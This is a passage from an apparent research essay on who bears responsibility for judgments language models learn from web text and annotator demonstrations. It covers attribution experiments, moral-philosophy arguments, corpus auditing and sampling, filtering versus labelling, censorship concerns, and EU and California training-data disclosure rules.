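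Diffuse attitudes are the hardest to trace. Matlin and colleagues describe a 2025 experiment by Coalson and colleagues on toxic output from a model with 160 million parameters. Removing the 10% of documents with the most influence on toxicity reduced it by at most 10%. Removing half the documents reduced it by 33%, but made the model much worse at predicting ordinary text. The scores for each document's influence had confused toxic passages with common function words and odd tokens in harmless text. When the researchers instead penalised about 2% of the tokens, toxicity fell to between a quarter and a tenth of its previous level.

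That worked for toxicity, which often shows in particular words. None of these experiments traced a political opinion or a prejudice to its sources and confirmed the result by retraining. If a model associates professors with male pronouns, each accurate sentence about a male professor may have had almost no influence, and adding up thousands of these estimates could give the wrong total. Researchers could still train a second model on a corpus with a different balance of sentences about professors. If the association weakened, they would have traced it to that balance, but not to any one writer.

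## Who is responsible for judgments nobody chose as labels

If a model repeats a prejudice that it learned from thousands of writers who had never heard of language models, it's tempting to conclude that nobody is responsible. The argument goes like this:

1. People are responsible for an outcome only if they had some control over it and knew the relevant facts.
2. The authors had no control over the training and usually didn't know about it.
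3. The developers didn't choose the individual words and couldn't have read them all.
4. Nobody else chose the words as labels either.
5. So nobody is responsible for the judgments that the model learned from them.

In *The responsibility gap*, Matthias (2004) makes a well-known argument of this kind about machines that learn. In one example, an office elevator learns from the building's traffic and leaves an executive waiting for half an hour, so he misses a meeting. The manufacturer couldn't have predicted this, because the elevator had adjusted its own settings while in use. Matthias concludes that it would be unjust to hold the manufacturer responsible.

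The argument fits language models less well than elevators. The elevator learned from its passengers after the sale, whereas a language model learns mostly before release, from text its developer selected. The developer can also test the finished model. Even for elevators, Matthias concedes in a footnote that the manufacturer might be responsible for selling them without a proper warning.

The word "responsible" has several meanings. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Computing and Moral Responsibility* notes that responsibility overlaps with causation, blame, liability and accountability. Someone can help cause an error without deserving blame for it, or have a duty to correct an error that was nobody's fault.

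### Choosing a rule instead of the words

Somebody chose the corpus, and somebody chose a loss function that treats every word in it as the right answer, even though nobody chose the word "Sydney" in 700 documents as a label. A teacher who marks exams with an answer key she found in a drawer has likewise chosen to use the key, though she didn't choose its answers.

Developers can foresee many of the results of choosing a filter. Leaving text unfiltered is also a decision with a predictable effect, because a model trained on that text will roughly reproduce its proportions. Curators already choose filters by their effect on test scores. They could also compare filters by their effect on dialect or political opinion, although that would take more work.

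Few people would have guessed that removing toxic text could make a model easier to misuse, and a developer who removed it in good faith deserves little blame for that result. But developers can foresee more as researchers publish. Since Hofmann and colleagues reported in 2024 that models associate African American Vernacular English with negative adjectives, developers have had good reason to check for this association.

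### Nobody can read trillions of words

FineWeb contains 15 trillion tokens, or roughly 11 trillion words. One person reading full-time at 250 words a minute would need about 375,000 years to finish, which is a good reason not to expect a developer to know about every page.

Developers can, however, learn what a corpus is like without reading all of it. A random sample of 10,000 documents is enough to estimate the share of any kind of document to within about one percentage point, regardless of the corpus's size. Sampling works badly for rare text. If one document in a million contains a claim, a sample of 10,000 has only about a 1% chance of including it. The size of the corpus is therefore a good excuse for missing a single page with a poet's wrong birthday, but not for missing a pattern that runs through millions of pages.

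A developer still has to know what to look for. Someone who read 10,000 accurate sentences about professors might notice nothing wrong unless she counted the pronouns. She could also ask the finished model about professors, which takes minutes.

Matthias argues that statistical knowledge doesn't settle the question of responsibility, because knowing that 97% of elevators run close to their best performance doesn't guarantee that a particular elevator won't fail. This seems right about a single case like that of the executive on the 34th floor. But a complaint that a model rates speakers of Nigerian Pidgin as worse tenants is about a statistical tendency, which the developer can measure before anyone uses the model.

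### Small contributions and many hands

Removing any one of the 700 Sydney documents would hardly change the model, so each author could say that her post made no difference.

Derek Parfit argued in *Reasons and Persons* (1984) that an act isn't excused just because its effect is too small to notice. He imagined a thousand torturers who each press a button that slightly increases the current through each of a thousand victims. No victim can feel a single press, but together the presses cause severe pain. Parfit thought that each torturer acts wrongly because the act belongs to a set of acts that together cause harm.

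The torturers know what they are doing together, but most people who wrote old forum posts had no idea that anyone would combine their words. Parfit's argument applies better to the developers who build models from those posts. Suppose ten landlords screen applicants with ten different models, all biased against Nigerian Pidgin. Each developer could say that the other nine landlords would have rejected the applicant anyway. But developers now know, or could easily find out, that their models share this bias, so the excuse is as weak for them as for the torturers.

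Christopher Kutz's *Complicity* (2000) puts more weight on intention. Kutz argues that people are accountable for what a group does if they intentionally take part, even if their own part makes no difference. He discusses the bombing of Dresden, in which no single airman had much effect on the destruction. An engineer who writes a language filter intentionally takes part in building a model, but a woman who posts about her holiday in Sydney doesn't, even if a developer later uses the post.

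Many engineers could still be responsible. In *Moral Responsibility of Public Officials*, Thompson (1980) called this the problem of many hands, where so many officials contribute to a government's decisions that it is hard to hold any of them responsible. He rejected the two usual solutions, blaming whoever is at the top and blaming the organisation as a whole, and preferred to ask what each person contributed and whether they acted willingly. For a corpus, that would mean asking who set the quality classifier's cut-off, what they knew about its effects and whether they could have refused.

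Nissenbaum (1996) applied the problem to computing and named three more barriers to accountability: dismissing failures as unavoidable "bugs", blaming the computer, and owning software without accepting liability for it. *Accountability in an Algorithmic Society* (2022) applies all four to machine learning. The three that Nissenbaum added are easy to find in the current industry. *A Human-Centric Framework for Data Attribution in Large Language Models* (Wührl, Ruckdeschel and colleagues, 2026) reports that OpenAI has defended the verbatim copying of training text in court as a "rare bug". Microsoft's terms for Copilot described it as for entertainment only and left users responsible for any copyright violations. Microsoft called the description outdated, but it was still in the terms in May 2026.

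Kiener (2025), in *AI and Responsibility*, argues that the difficulty is too much responsibility rather than too little. On this view, a person is answerable for a harm if she caused it and had a duty to guard against it, even if she did nothing wrong. A careful lorry driver who runs over a child through bad luck still owes the family an explanation. Kiener suggests that when a lorry drives itself, many people may be in the driver's position, including software engineers, testers and the people who designed the warnings.

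Kiener's second condition excludes the holiday blogger, who had no duty to guard against what a model might learn from her text, but not the developer, who did. Still, answerability is a fairly weak kind of responsibility. Kiener allows that "I did my best" can be a sufficient answer when the facts are clear, which wouldn't help an applicant who lost a flat. So it also matters who benefits and who can put things right.

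### Comparing the candidates

Hopkins, Klyman and colleagues (2025), in *Recourse, Repair, Reparation, & Prevention*, distinguish between stopping, correcting, compensating for and preventing a harm. They point out that people designed the chains of companies behind AI products, even though the chains look as if they grew by themselves. This appearance lets companies assume they have little responsibility.

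| Candidate | Control | Knowledge | Benefit | Ability to repair |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Authors | Their own words | Usually none of the training | Seldom any | Almost none |
| Institutions that flood or censor | Much of the text on some subjects | Their own aims, though often not the training | Influence | Can stop, but copies remain |
| Crawlers and dataset makers | Collection and filters | The corpus's general make-up | Reputation, sometimes money | Can correct the dataset, but not models already trained on it |
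| Developers | Training text, loss and post-training | The model's behaviour, from tests | Revenue and investment | Can retrain, adjust or withdraw the model |
| Deployers | Instructions, settings and uses | Their own users and tasks | Revenue or lower costs | Can stop using the model, but usually can't correct it |

An author is responsible to her readers for what she writes, but a model's developer puts the text to a different use. *Lessons from Archives* (Jo and Gebru, 2020) uses news as an example. Publishers write articles to keep their readers, not to train models, so only the researchers who use the articles can take responsibility for the effect on a model.

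The lack of consent is a further reason to hold the developer responsible. Bozenhard (2026), in *Inspirational Responsibility, Intellectual Property, and AI Training*, notes that the creators of training data have often neither consented nor been paid. A developer who uses text without asking is alone in deciding to give it a new purpose, and so can't pass the responsibility back to the author. Many authors now know that companies train models on web pages, but that doesn't mean they have agreed to it.

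A website's owner can consent to AI training without the consent of the people who wrote its content. Bozenhard criticises a proposal by McIntyre that would let website owners forbid AI crawlers, much as galleries forbid photography. The proposal relies on creators to negotiate with the owners, and few creators have the bargaining power. For example, Meta trains its models on public Facebook and Instagram posts going back to 2007, and users in many countries have no practical way to refuse except to leave.

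Even website owners who prohibit scraping often have their sites scraped. Lee, Hong and colleagues (2025), in *How Do Data Owners Say No?*, studied a dataset of 12.8 billion links to images with captions. Among English samples from the 50 most common domains, 60% came from sites whose terms prohibit scraping. These domains were image hosts, so the figure may differ for plain text.

Training on text without the author's consent wrongs the author, but it doesn't make the model's judgment any worse. If an encyclopedia article called Sydney the capital of Australia, the model would learn the same error whether or not the developer had paid for the article.

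A government that sends scripts to newspapers has much more control over a corpus than any private author, and it means to influence opinion. It may not have meant to influence models, but people can fairly hold it responsible when its wording spreads further than it planned. Anyone who plants text for crawlers to find is even more clearly responsible. Censors are also responsible for what they remove.

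Newspapers that block crawlers also change the corpus, but they are not to blame for the change because they have no general duty to supply training data.

**Crawlers and dataset makers.** People who collect text can pass responsibility on to those who use it. Lee and colleagues' dataset contains links instead of images, so whoever uses it has to download the images and comply with each site's terms. Wührl and colleagues describe a related practice called "data laundering", in which companies commercially use data that non-profit or academic groups collected. This lets the collectors say they only did research, while the companies say the data was already public. A collector who knows that companies use a dataset this way shares some responsibility for that use, though usually less than the companies that profit.

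Developers score highest overall on control, knowledge, benefit and ability to repair, and they bear the main responsibility for most learned judgments. Khosrowi, Finn and Clark (2024) reach a compatible view through different reasoning in *Engaging the many-hands problem of generative-AI outputs*. They argue that developers usually have little control over a particular output but do control a system's general tendencies, and are responsible for those. For example, they say it would be implausible to hold a user responsible when an innocuous prompt to an image generator produces pictures full of racist stereotypes.

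A small team that builds a model on an open corpus filtered by someone else may not have the money to repeat the filtering, so its duty to repair may be smaller than a large company's. It can still test the model and publish what it finds, so its duty to warn is about the same.

**Deployers.** A company that builds a product on somebody else's model chooses what to use it for. If a letting agency uses a chatbot to rank tenants by their messages, the agency is responsible for that use, even though it had no part in the training. A warning from the developer increases the agency's responsibility but doesn't remove the developer's. Switching to another model may be expensive, as Hopkins and colleagues point out, because companies often build their products around one model's quirks, but the agency can always go back to reading the messages itself.

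### Collecting text as archivists do

Jo and Gebru think that data collectors should accept more responsibility from the start. They compare machine learning with the work of archivists, who have long experience of deciding whose records to keep. Researchers who collect text from the web tend to take whatever is available, an approach Jo and Gebru call "laissez-faire". Many archivists take an "interventionist" approach, deciding what a collection is for and then looking for material that belongs in it. The Schlesinger Library, for example, exists to document women's lives.

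They recommend several practices from archives:

- a mission statement that names the groups and subjects a dataset should cover
- outreach to people whose writing is missing, with a chance for them to mark material as sensitive
- records of what curators added and removed
- review by several people, within a full-time profession that has a code of ethics

Under this approach, a developer who wanted a model to understand Nigerian Pidgin would make that a goal at the start and invite Pidgin speakers to contribute. At present, a model learns from whichever Pidgin pages are online and pass the filters.

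This approach makes it much easier to say who chose the text, but it doesn't necessarily make the selection fairer. Jo and Gebru acknowledge that archives concentrated on governments and elites until the 1960s. The developers of TildeOpen intervened openly against Russian propaganda, and probably removed some dissidents' writing as well. Today's corpora are also too large for people to review every document, although curators could review websites and other sources. Jo and Gebru claim only that text from the web needs some intervention, not that more is always better.

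Archivists have answered that people making the comparison should pay more attention to provenance, a basic principle of archival work. Records make sense only in the context in which somebody created them, so archivists traditionally keep one creator's records together and in their original order. Curators of training corpora usually drop pages one at a time and mix the rest, which may separate a satirical article from the satirical website it came from.

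Provenance also covers more people than the author. Nesmith (2006) discusses a journal that a fur trader wrote on birch bark in 1802–1803. Its history includes the trader, the Aboriginal communities that wrote on bark, the family that kept the journal and the editors who published it in 1999. Similarly, the history of a Communist Party phrase on a machine manufacturer's website includes the officials who wrote it, the newspaper that printed it and whoever copied it. It would be misleading to name one of them as "the creator", or to use a form with room for only one name. Some archivists therefore want people trained to interpret a dataset's history, not just a better standard for documenting it.

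They also warn against filling every gap in an archive. Some people are missing because they chose to stay out, and a developer who tried to represent everyone could override that choice. This is a reason to ask people for text rather than scrape more of it.

Caswell and Cifor (2016) argue that archivists have responsibilities to four groups: the people who create records, the people the records describe, the people who use them, and the wider community. The second group matters a great deal for learned prejudice, because a model can lower a Pidgin speaker's chances of getting a flat even if she has never posted online or used a chatbot.

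### Credit and blame

*Generative AI entails a credit–blame asymmetry* (2023) argues that people can deserve blame for a model's bad output without deserving matching credit for its good output. Someone who gets a chatbot to write an excellent essay deserves little credit because she has done little of the work. If she publishes a false accusation that the chatbot wrote, she deserves blame for carelessly failing to check it, however little skill or work she contributed.

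The asymmetry may be reversed for people who wrote found text. People can deserve credit for a contribution they didn't know they were making, but they are normally to blame only if they knew or should have known. A doctor whose clear pages about warts helped a model give good advice might reasonably want recognition, but a man who got Australia's capital wrong in 2009 doesn't owe the model's users an apology.

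Khosrowi and colleagues offer a way to decide how much credit each contributor deserves. They treat every output as the work of a group and ask how different it would have been without each member's contribution, how much control that person had, how original the contribution was, and how directly it shaped the result. They compare an artist whose distinctive style a system can imitate with a man who posted 27 ordinary pictures of his cat. The system couldn't reproduce the style without the artist's work, while the cat pictures made no recognisable difference.

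On this account, the artist has a claim to be asked for consent regardless of copyright, because he might not want to be a co-creator with strangers whose values he doesn't share. Most opinions and errors in found text are more like the cat pictures, so the people who wrote them deserve little credit or blame. By the same reasoning, a distinctive propagandist deserves more of both.

Khosrowi and colleagues also allow that an AI system can be a co-creator. This may help stop users from claiming too much credit, but it works badly for blame. A model can't compensate anyone, and holding it responsible would make the computer a scapegoat. Bozenhard takes the more common view that only persons can answer for what they learn.

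Companies sometimes divide credit and blame in their own favour. Wührl and colleagues report that OpenAI argued in a German court that users were responsible when their prompts produced copyrighted song lyrics. The court rejected this argument. A developer can't consistently take credit for a model's knowledge of medicine and blame "the internet" for its prejudices, since the model learned both from found text under the same rule. But a developer who worked hard to reduce those prejudices deserves credit for that work.

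Wührl and colleagues propose that five affected groups should negotiate how attribution works for each use: creators, publishers, platforms, AI companies and users. These groups first agree on who should take part, then on what attribution should achieve, and finally on what the system should attribute and how. A novelist may want payment, for example, while an academic may be content with citations. Wührl and colleagues expect the process to resemble the long struggle over labour rights, because individual authors have little power against large companies.

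The proposal is more useful for assigning credit than blame, because novelists will negotiate for recognition but nobody will ask to be named as the source of a prejudice. The five groups also leave out people whom a model only describes, although Wührl and colleagues say that representatives of the public interest could join. Without those representatives, the negotiators could agree on a fair price for text that harms people outside the negotiation.

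### Who owns an annotator's judgment

Responsibility is easier to trace for commissioned demonstrations than for found text. The developer writes the instructions, pays for the answers and can review them before training. The annotator knows her answer is meant for a model, so she takes part intentionally, in Kutz's sense, unlike someone who wrote a web page.

The judgment behind a label isn't necessarily mainly the annotator's. The InstructGPT contractors put helpfulness first because OpenAI told them to. An annotator given such instructions is responsible for applying them honestly and carefully. Following them would be a serious wrong of her own only in extreme cases, such as an instruction to favour answers that help people commit fraud. Even then, Thompson's questions about willingness matter, because an annotator who needs the money and doesn't know what the product is for is less free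 to refuse than the manager who wrote the instruction.

Instructions also leave gaps. The contractors often disagreed about which answer was better, and when they did, the result could depend on who got the task. A choice that the instructions don't settle is more the annotator's own. But the developer is responsible for the overall pattern, because it decided whom to hire, whether to ask several people and how to combine their answers. A staffing company that hires the annotators shares this responsibility to the extent that it makes those decisions.

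Annotators risk being blamed for a model's mistakes without getting credit for its reliability. An article on AIhub, a website about AI research, discusses the "moral crumple zone", Elish's term for people who absorb the blame when an automated system fails. The article adds that these people also do much of the work that prevents failures, while the AI gets the credit for being reliable. For example, if an annotator corrects "Sydney" to "Canberra" a hundred times, users will think the model knows geography, but if she misses one error, her employer can point to her mistake.

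An employer could instead accept responsibility in advance. *Can we bridge AI's responsibility gap at will?* considers whether people can take responsibility for harm caused by AI just by saying so, much as they can give permission. A developer that publishes its instructions and promises to answer for the results comes close to taking responsibility in this way. The promise would matter most to annotators, who could otherwise be blamed for rules they didn't write.

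Responsibility is much harder to trace when a model writes the demonstrations, as ChatGPT did for the WildChat conversations that made other models more neutral on immigration. No annotator had decided that refusing was the right way to answer those questions. OpenAI was responsible for ChatGPT's tendency to refuse, but it didn't choose to train the new models on those refusals. The people who chose the dataset did, and they could have read a few hundred of the answers first.

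## How auditing and filtering should differ for found text and demonstrations

Developers must find out what is in the training data before they can take responsibility for what a model learns from it. At 250 words a minute, one person can read 1,000 demonstrations of 300 words each in about 20 hours, so two people could each read the whole set in a week and compare notes. A web corpus is too large to read in full, so auditors have to take random samples of it or search it for particular content.

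### Sampling and searching

If a fraction p of the documents contain something, the chance that a random sample of n documents misses it completely is

chance of missing it = (1 − p)ⁿ

If content appears in one document per million, a sample of 10,000 documents has a 99% chance of missing it. To have a 95% chance of seeing at least one such document, an auditor needs to sample about 3 million documents, or roughly 3/p, where p is the fraction of documents with that content.

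| How common the content is | Chance that 10,000 random documents include it | Documents needed for a 95% chance |
|---|---|---|
| 1 in 1,000 | Over 99.9% | 3,000 |
| 1 in 10,000 | 63% | 30,000 |
| 1 in 100,000 | 9.5% | 300,000 |
| 1 in 1,000,000 | 1% | 3 million |

At a minute per document, 3 million documents would take one person about 25 years of full-time work.

Rare content can still matter. The 1,000 documents that name a capital for Australia in the running example would be only one in a million in a corpus of a billion. A random sample of 3 million documents would include about three of them, too few to show that Sydney outnumbers Canberra by 7 to 3. To estimate Sydney's share to within 10 percentage points, an auditor would need about 80 of them, which would require a random sample of about 80 million documents. A search for "capital of Australia" could find most of the 1,000 at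 once.

The advantage of searching depends on how many of the relevant documents the search finds and how much else it returns:

gain = share of relevant documents found / share of corpus returned

Suppose a classifier flags one document in 1,000 and catches 80% of the relevant ones. Relevant documents are then 800 times as common (0.8/0.001) among the flagged documents as in the whole corpus, so the auditor has to read about 3,750 flagged documents instead of 3 million unfiltered ones.

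Searching therefore works better than sampling when the content is rare and the auditor can describe it, as with a name, a web address or a slur. But it won't find problems nobody has thought of or show how much it missed. In the example, the 20% that the search missed make up about one in 5 million of the unflagged documents, so the auditor would need a random sample of about 15 million to have a good chance of seeing one.

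Running two different searches gives a partial check. If one finds 400 documents, the other finds 300, and 150 appear in both, the total should be about 400 × 300/150 = 800. This assumes the searches miss documents independently, but both will tend to miss the same difficult cases, such as sarcasm, so the true total is probably higher.

Some sets of demonstrations are also too large for a small team to read in full. At 300 words each, the million or so behind Tülu 3 would take one person about ten years. A large company could pay for that, but a small team would have to sample. Reading the examples is also not a sufficient check, so auditors need to test the trained model too. When Paulo and colleagues removed the bad career advice that a safety classifier rated most harmful, the retrained model behaved no better.

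### What an audit should record

An audit of found text has to describe what mostly automatic tools selected from other people's writing, while an audit of demonstrations has to cover decisions about how a model should answer.

| Found text | Demonstrations |
|---|---|
| Sources, with the dates of collection | The instructions, including earlier versions |
| Estimated composition, with sample sizes and classifier error rates | Who wrote or rated each example, or which model did and with what prompt |
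| Each filter's rule, cut-off and examples of good text | Every annotator's rating, before anyone combines them |
| What each filter removed, and from which kinds of author | Who reviewed the examples, and what they changed |

Such information usually goes in a datasheet, a structured document proposed by Gebru and colleagues that describes a dataset's contents, intended uses and limitations. *Ethics Whitepaper* (Ungless, Vitsakis and colleagues, 2024), a guide to research on language models, recommends a datasheet for every dataset that researchers produce.

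A datasheet can be accurate but uninformative. The datasheet for CommonPool, the public dataset of image links and captions that Lee and colleagues studied, described the presence of sensitive data as "highly likely". In *A Common Pool of Privacy Problems*, Hong, Hutson and colleagues (2025) looked for such data and found credit card and passport numbers. They also estimated that at least 136,000 of the images showed people's résumés. The curators had used an automatic tool to blur faces, but by the audit's estimate it missed at least 100 million. Someone deciding whether to use the dataset needs those estimates as well as the warning.

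Companies often don't disclose their training data, and the auditors could not find out which commercial models had trained on CommonPool. People had downloaded it and its smaller versions 2.2 million times. The curators meant it for academic research, but the licence on the links allows commercial use.

Text corpora have the same problem, but researchers can at least search the open ones. Ungless and colleagues describe *What's In My Big Data?*, a tool that Elazar and colleagues used to examine ten corpora, including C4 and the Pile. Elazar's team found low-quality text, sensitive data and test questions used to evaluate models. In another audit, Subramani and colleagues found tens of millions of pieces of personal information in C4 and the Pile.

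A finished corpus doesn't show what the filters removed, so curators should keep a random sample of the documents each filter rejects, with the reason for each rejection. Ten thousand documents per filter would be enough to show which common kinds it removes. Finding out whose documents they were is harder. Lucy and colleagues used website creators' descriptions of themselves, which are more reliable than guesses based on dialect. Some rejected pages will contain private information, so curators may have to show those pages to auditors instead of publishing them.

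For demonstrations, the missing information is often about the annotators. *A Taxonomy of Challenges to Curating Fair Datasets* (Zhao, Scheuerman and colleagues, 2024) reports interviews with 30 people who had built datasets meant to be fair. Some had hired annotators through outside companies that wouldn't reveal who the annotators were or exactly what they earned. In some countries, it may be illegal to ask annotators about parts of their personal lives. A record of "who rated" may therefore have to be limited to general information, such as the country and the hiring criteria.

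Keeping every rating is easier, and it affects training directly. One curator told Zhao and colleagues that majority voting can "squash or stifle diverse opinions" on subjective tasks. Suppose each annotator has a 70% chance of preferring answer A. If the developer asks five of them and keeps only the majority's choice, that choice will be A about 84% of the time. A reward model trained on individual choices would learn a reward gap of 0.85 between the two answers, but one trained on the majority votes would learn a gap of 1.64. Majority voting would therefore nearly double the apparent strength of the same preferences.

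### Different grounds for removing text

When a developer deletes the demonstration "The capital of Australia is Sydney", the dataset stops presenting that sentence as a good answer. The demonstration had no other purpose, so the developer loses little. A developer can remove a doubtful demonstration without proving that it does harm, and can usually have someone write a better one.

A forum post with the same sentence is also evidence that somebody believed it. If a filter removed all 700 Sydney documents, the model would name the right capital but might not be able to tell a teacher writing a quiz that Sydney is a common wrong answer. The loss is greater with opinions, because a model trained without any arguments against free childcare can't explain to a supporter why other people oppose it.

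Keeping found text isn't neutral, because training on it makes the model more likely to repeat it. But a developer can often leave an error or opinion in the corpus and use demonstrations to change how the assistant answers. This works less well for a private person's address or instructions for making a weapon, because the danger is that the model has the information at all.

Ungless and colleagues point out that what counts as "dirty" text is highly subjective. They advise curators to treat harm as a matter of degree and to justify where they draw the line. For found text, a good justification would include:

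- the harm that the text would do through a trained model, and to whom
- evidence from trained models that removing the text reduces that harm
- a reason why labels, added documents or post-training wouldn't work as well
- an estimate of which authors and subjects lose text, including by mistake
- a published rule that outsiders can test and challenge

Reviewers can usually judge a single demonstration by asking whether the assistant should answer like that. Developers still need to check the whole set after removing examples. If reviewers mostly remove answers on one side of a political question, the set will be one-sided even if every remaining answer is good. Developers also need to keep the worse answers in preference data, because a reward model learns from comparing them with the better ones.

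### Broad filtering, minimal filtering and labelling

People who favour broad filtering can point to harms that are difficult to undo. If a model has memorised someone's address, deleting the page from the corpus afterwards doesn't remove the address from the model. Once a developer releases a model's weights, anyone can train away its refusals, whereas O'Brien and colleagues found that a model pretrained without text on biological threats was slow to learn the subject later. No author has a right to be in a training corpus, and a dropped page stays online for human readers. With trillions of words available, losing some harmless pages along with the dangerous ones may be a small loss.

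This argument is convincing when a few surviving documents could do serious damage. It is weaker for insults and unpopular opinions, which a model can reconstruct from ordinary language.

One argument for minimal filtering is that filters make more mistakes with some dialects and subjects than with others. Another is that models trained without toxic text are worse at recognising it. A developer that leaves the corpus mostly alone also has to set the model's behaviour in post-training, where the instructions and examples are short enough for outsiders to read and dispute if the developer publishes them. However, minimal filtering depends on post-training working and its effects lasting, and it does nothing for people whose private information is in the corpus.

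Labelling a page keeps both its text and the curator's judgment of it. A filter can only keep or drop the page, but a label can record that three out of five annotators found it abusive, and a later curator can change the label. A model trained on labelled text can learn what people say in abusive pages while learning to avoid saying it.

But labels give little protection once a model's weights are public, and they are as open to political misuse as deletion. A government could have all criticism of its leaders labeled as hostile, and the model would learn to avoid it.

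On current evidence, developers seem justified in deleting personal information and technical knowledge that could help someone cause mass harm. For abusive text, labelling is a better choice than deletion. Political opinions should mostly stay in the corpus without a negative label, because developers can decide in post-training how an assistant should discuss them.

### Filtering as a tool for censorship

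A filter that removes instructions for making a weapon can also remove a massacre from history. Ball and Hackemann (2026), in *Position*, argue that researchers who work on making models safe are unintentionally building a "censor's toolkit". They compare three places where a government or company could use these methods to control information:

| Stage | What it takes | How deep the change goes |
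|---|---|---|
| Filtering before pretraining | Very high computing costs and access to the whole training process | Fundamental |
| Post-training | Moderate to high computing costs and access to the model's weights | Persistent, but possible to undo |
| Controls while the model runs, such as hidden instructions | Little computing power | Superficial |

Ball and Hackemann's evidence comes mostly from China. They cite a 2024 *Financial Times* report that Chinese AI companies filter out "problematic" information and build lists of forbidden keywords. The *People's Daily*, the Communist Party's newspaper, has developed a "mainstream values corpus" for training. China's internet regulator also reportedly makes companies prepare 5,000 to 10,000 prompts that a model must refuse, about half of them about political ideology and criticism of the party. Ball and Hackemann extend their warning to private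 companies, giving Elon Musk's changes to the chatbot Grok as an example.

All alignment changes what a model says, so identifying misuse requires a test. Under one test, a use of alignment is misuse if it violates internationally recognised human rights, such as freedom of expression and access to information, or if it serves a few powerful actors at the expense of users who can neither see nor challenge the decision.

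Ball and Hackemann consider the objection that the danger is exaggerated, because governments can censor AI in other ways, such as by banning foreign models, and because courts and laws protect people in democracies. They answer that legal protection depends on a strong rule of law and on a state's ability to check what companies do. Bans are also easier to notice, since people know when their government has blocked a chatbot but may not notice that a permitted one was never trained on text about an event.

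The other reply is that alignment research should stop because the danger is so serious. On this view, adults should be free to ask for what they like, and tricks that get around a model's safeguards are a kind of insurance, like virtual private networks for people behind a national firewall. Ball and Hackemann reject this because unaligned models can also hurt people, citing reports of suicides after conversations with chatbots. They want independent audits, tests for suppressed information, competition between models and better public education.

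Judging by the filtering experiments, a censor would probably do better at making a model ignorant of a protest than at making it loyal to the government. Knowledge of a banned event, with its own names, dates and places, resembles the medical and biological knowledge that researchers have successfully filtered out. A general dislike of the government is harder to filter out, as other attitudes are. The censor would need post-training to make the model loyal, and most of the Chinese evidence on refusals is also about post-training.

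The misuse test is harder to apply to borderline cases. TildeOpen's developers probably removed some dissidents' writing along with Russian propaganda, but they did it openly, so others could object or choose a different model. Openness protects people only if they have one of those options, since a government can announce its censorship rules and punish anyone who objects.

### What European law requires

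The European Union's AI Act has separate data rules for general-purpose models, such as large language models, and for high-risk systems, such as software that screens job applicants.

Providers of general-purpose models must publish a "sufficiently detailed" summary of the content they trained on. The European Commission's *Explanatory Notice and Template for the Public Summary of Training Content* (2025) sets the form. According to Blankvoort, Pandit and Gahntz (2026), in *Quality Assessment of Public Summary of Training Content for GPAI models*, the template runs to six pages and has three parts:

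1. general information about the provider, the model and the types of data
2. a list of sources, divided into public datasets, private datasets, crawled pages, user data, synthetic data and anything else
3. data processing, meaning how the provider respected copyright opt-outs and removed illegal content

A provider could complete the third part without explaining its quality filter. Providers must also keep technical documentation, which under the Act's Annex XI covers where the data came from and how they cleaned and filtered it. Regulators can ask for this documentation, but the public can't see it.

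These duties have applied since 2 August 2025, and providers of models that were already on the market have until 2 August 2027 to publish their summaries. The Commission has been able to enforce the duties since 2 August 2026. It can inspect models, restrict their access to the market and fine providers up to 3% of global turnover or €15 million, as Stan (2026) reports in *The EU can now inspect AI models, block market access*. The EU's AI Office sent providers its first formal requests for information on 24 August, according to Mätzler's *Takeaways for GPAI providers from the AI Office's first requests for information*.

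Before enforcement began, few providers had published a summary. In January 2026, Blankvoort and colleagues found none from OpenAI, Google, Anthropic, Meta, Mistral or xAI. They found four from other providers, and a similar document for Microsoft's Phi-4 that wasn't presented as a summary. They scored all five documents on up to 242 points.

| Model | Transparency | Usefulness |
|---|---|---|
| Apertus | 92.9% | 97.1% |
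| Bielik | 88.0% | 71.1% |
| Bria 3.2 | 87.0% | 94.7% |
| SmolLM3 | 82.5% | 86.0% |
| Phi-4 | 33.3% | 24.5% |

When asked whether it had used public data, Microsoft wrote in the Phi-4 document that it follows all relevant laws on personal information. A high score is only modest evidence of openness, because it mainly shows that the provider completed the form clearly. Bria scored well partly because it trained only on licensed data, for which the template requires little detail.

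The EU's July 2026 amendments to the Act delayed the duties for high-risk systems but, as Steptoe's *EU AI Act amendments enter into force* explains, not those for general-purpose models. *Regulation (EU) 2026/1744* (2026) postponed the high-risk duties to 2 December 2027 for systems that are high-risk because of their use, and to 2 August 2028 for those built into regulated products. From those dates, the data used to train and test these systems must meet quality criteria, and providers must look for and correct biases that could lead to discrimination or harm people's rights.

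The amendment also makes it easier to study whose text a filter removes. Providers of high-risk systems could already use sensitive personal data, such as people's ethnicity, to detect bias. A new Article 4a allows, but doesn't require, providers of other AI systems and models to do the same when strictly necessary. They must show that anonymised or synthetic data wouldn't work, and delete the sensitive data once they have corrected the bias. They also can't give other parties access to it, which protects the people concerned but makes it difficult for an outside auditor to repeat the analysis.

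Technical standards are also late. The European Parliament's *AI Act* (2025), a timeline updated in October 2026, reports that the first harmonised standard for high-risk systems, which covers quality management, came out that month. The Commission had not yet requested any standards for general-purpose models.

### What California requires

California's AB 2013 has required developers to publish summaries of their training data since 1 January 2026. It covers generative AI systems released to Californians since 2022, including free ones, but exempts some security, aviation and defence systems. *Can California force AI companies to reveal their training data?* (Popular AI, 2026) summarises the 12 required topics, which include the datasets' sources or owners, their approximate size, when they were collected, and whether they contain copyrighted or personal material. Developers must also say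 whether they cleaned the data and why.

| Information | EU public summary | California's AB 2013 |
|---|---|---|
| Sources | Yes, by type | Yes, sources or owners |
| Filtering | Copyright opt-outs and illegal content | Whether the developer cleaned the data, and why |
| Whose text the filters removed | Not required | Not required |
| Annotators' instructions and disagreements | Not required | Not required |

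AB 2013 sets no penalties, so the state would probably enforce it through its unfair competition law. OpenAI's disclosure lists broad groups of sources, such as public material, data from partners, information from users and human trainers, and synthetic data. xAI's is similarly general. An author couldn't learn from either disclosure whether a model had trained on her website.

xAI has sued to stop California from enforcing the law. It argues that the law forces it to speak, is too vague and takes its trade secrets. California replies that the summaries are factual information about a product, which helps people compare systems and work out where their biases might come from. A federal judge refused to block the law in March 2026, and an appeals court heard xAI's challenge on 18 November. By 28 November the court had not published a decision, so the duty remained in force. The result could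 affect other disclosure laws because, as the research organisation LawAI explains, American courts treat a requirement to publish information as a regulation of speech.

The Knight Institute's *xAI v. Bonta* (2026) supports disclosure because a few large companies control what the public can learn about these systems. Public summaries also cost developers far less than the item-by-item lists that some legislators want. In 2026 California's legislature again considered AB 412, a bill that would make developers identify the copyrighted works in their training data. Techdirt's *California’s AB 412 Still Demands AI Developers Do The Impossible* (2026) objects that this information often doesn't exist, because nobody keeps a complete record of who owns what on the web.

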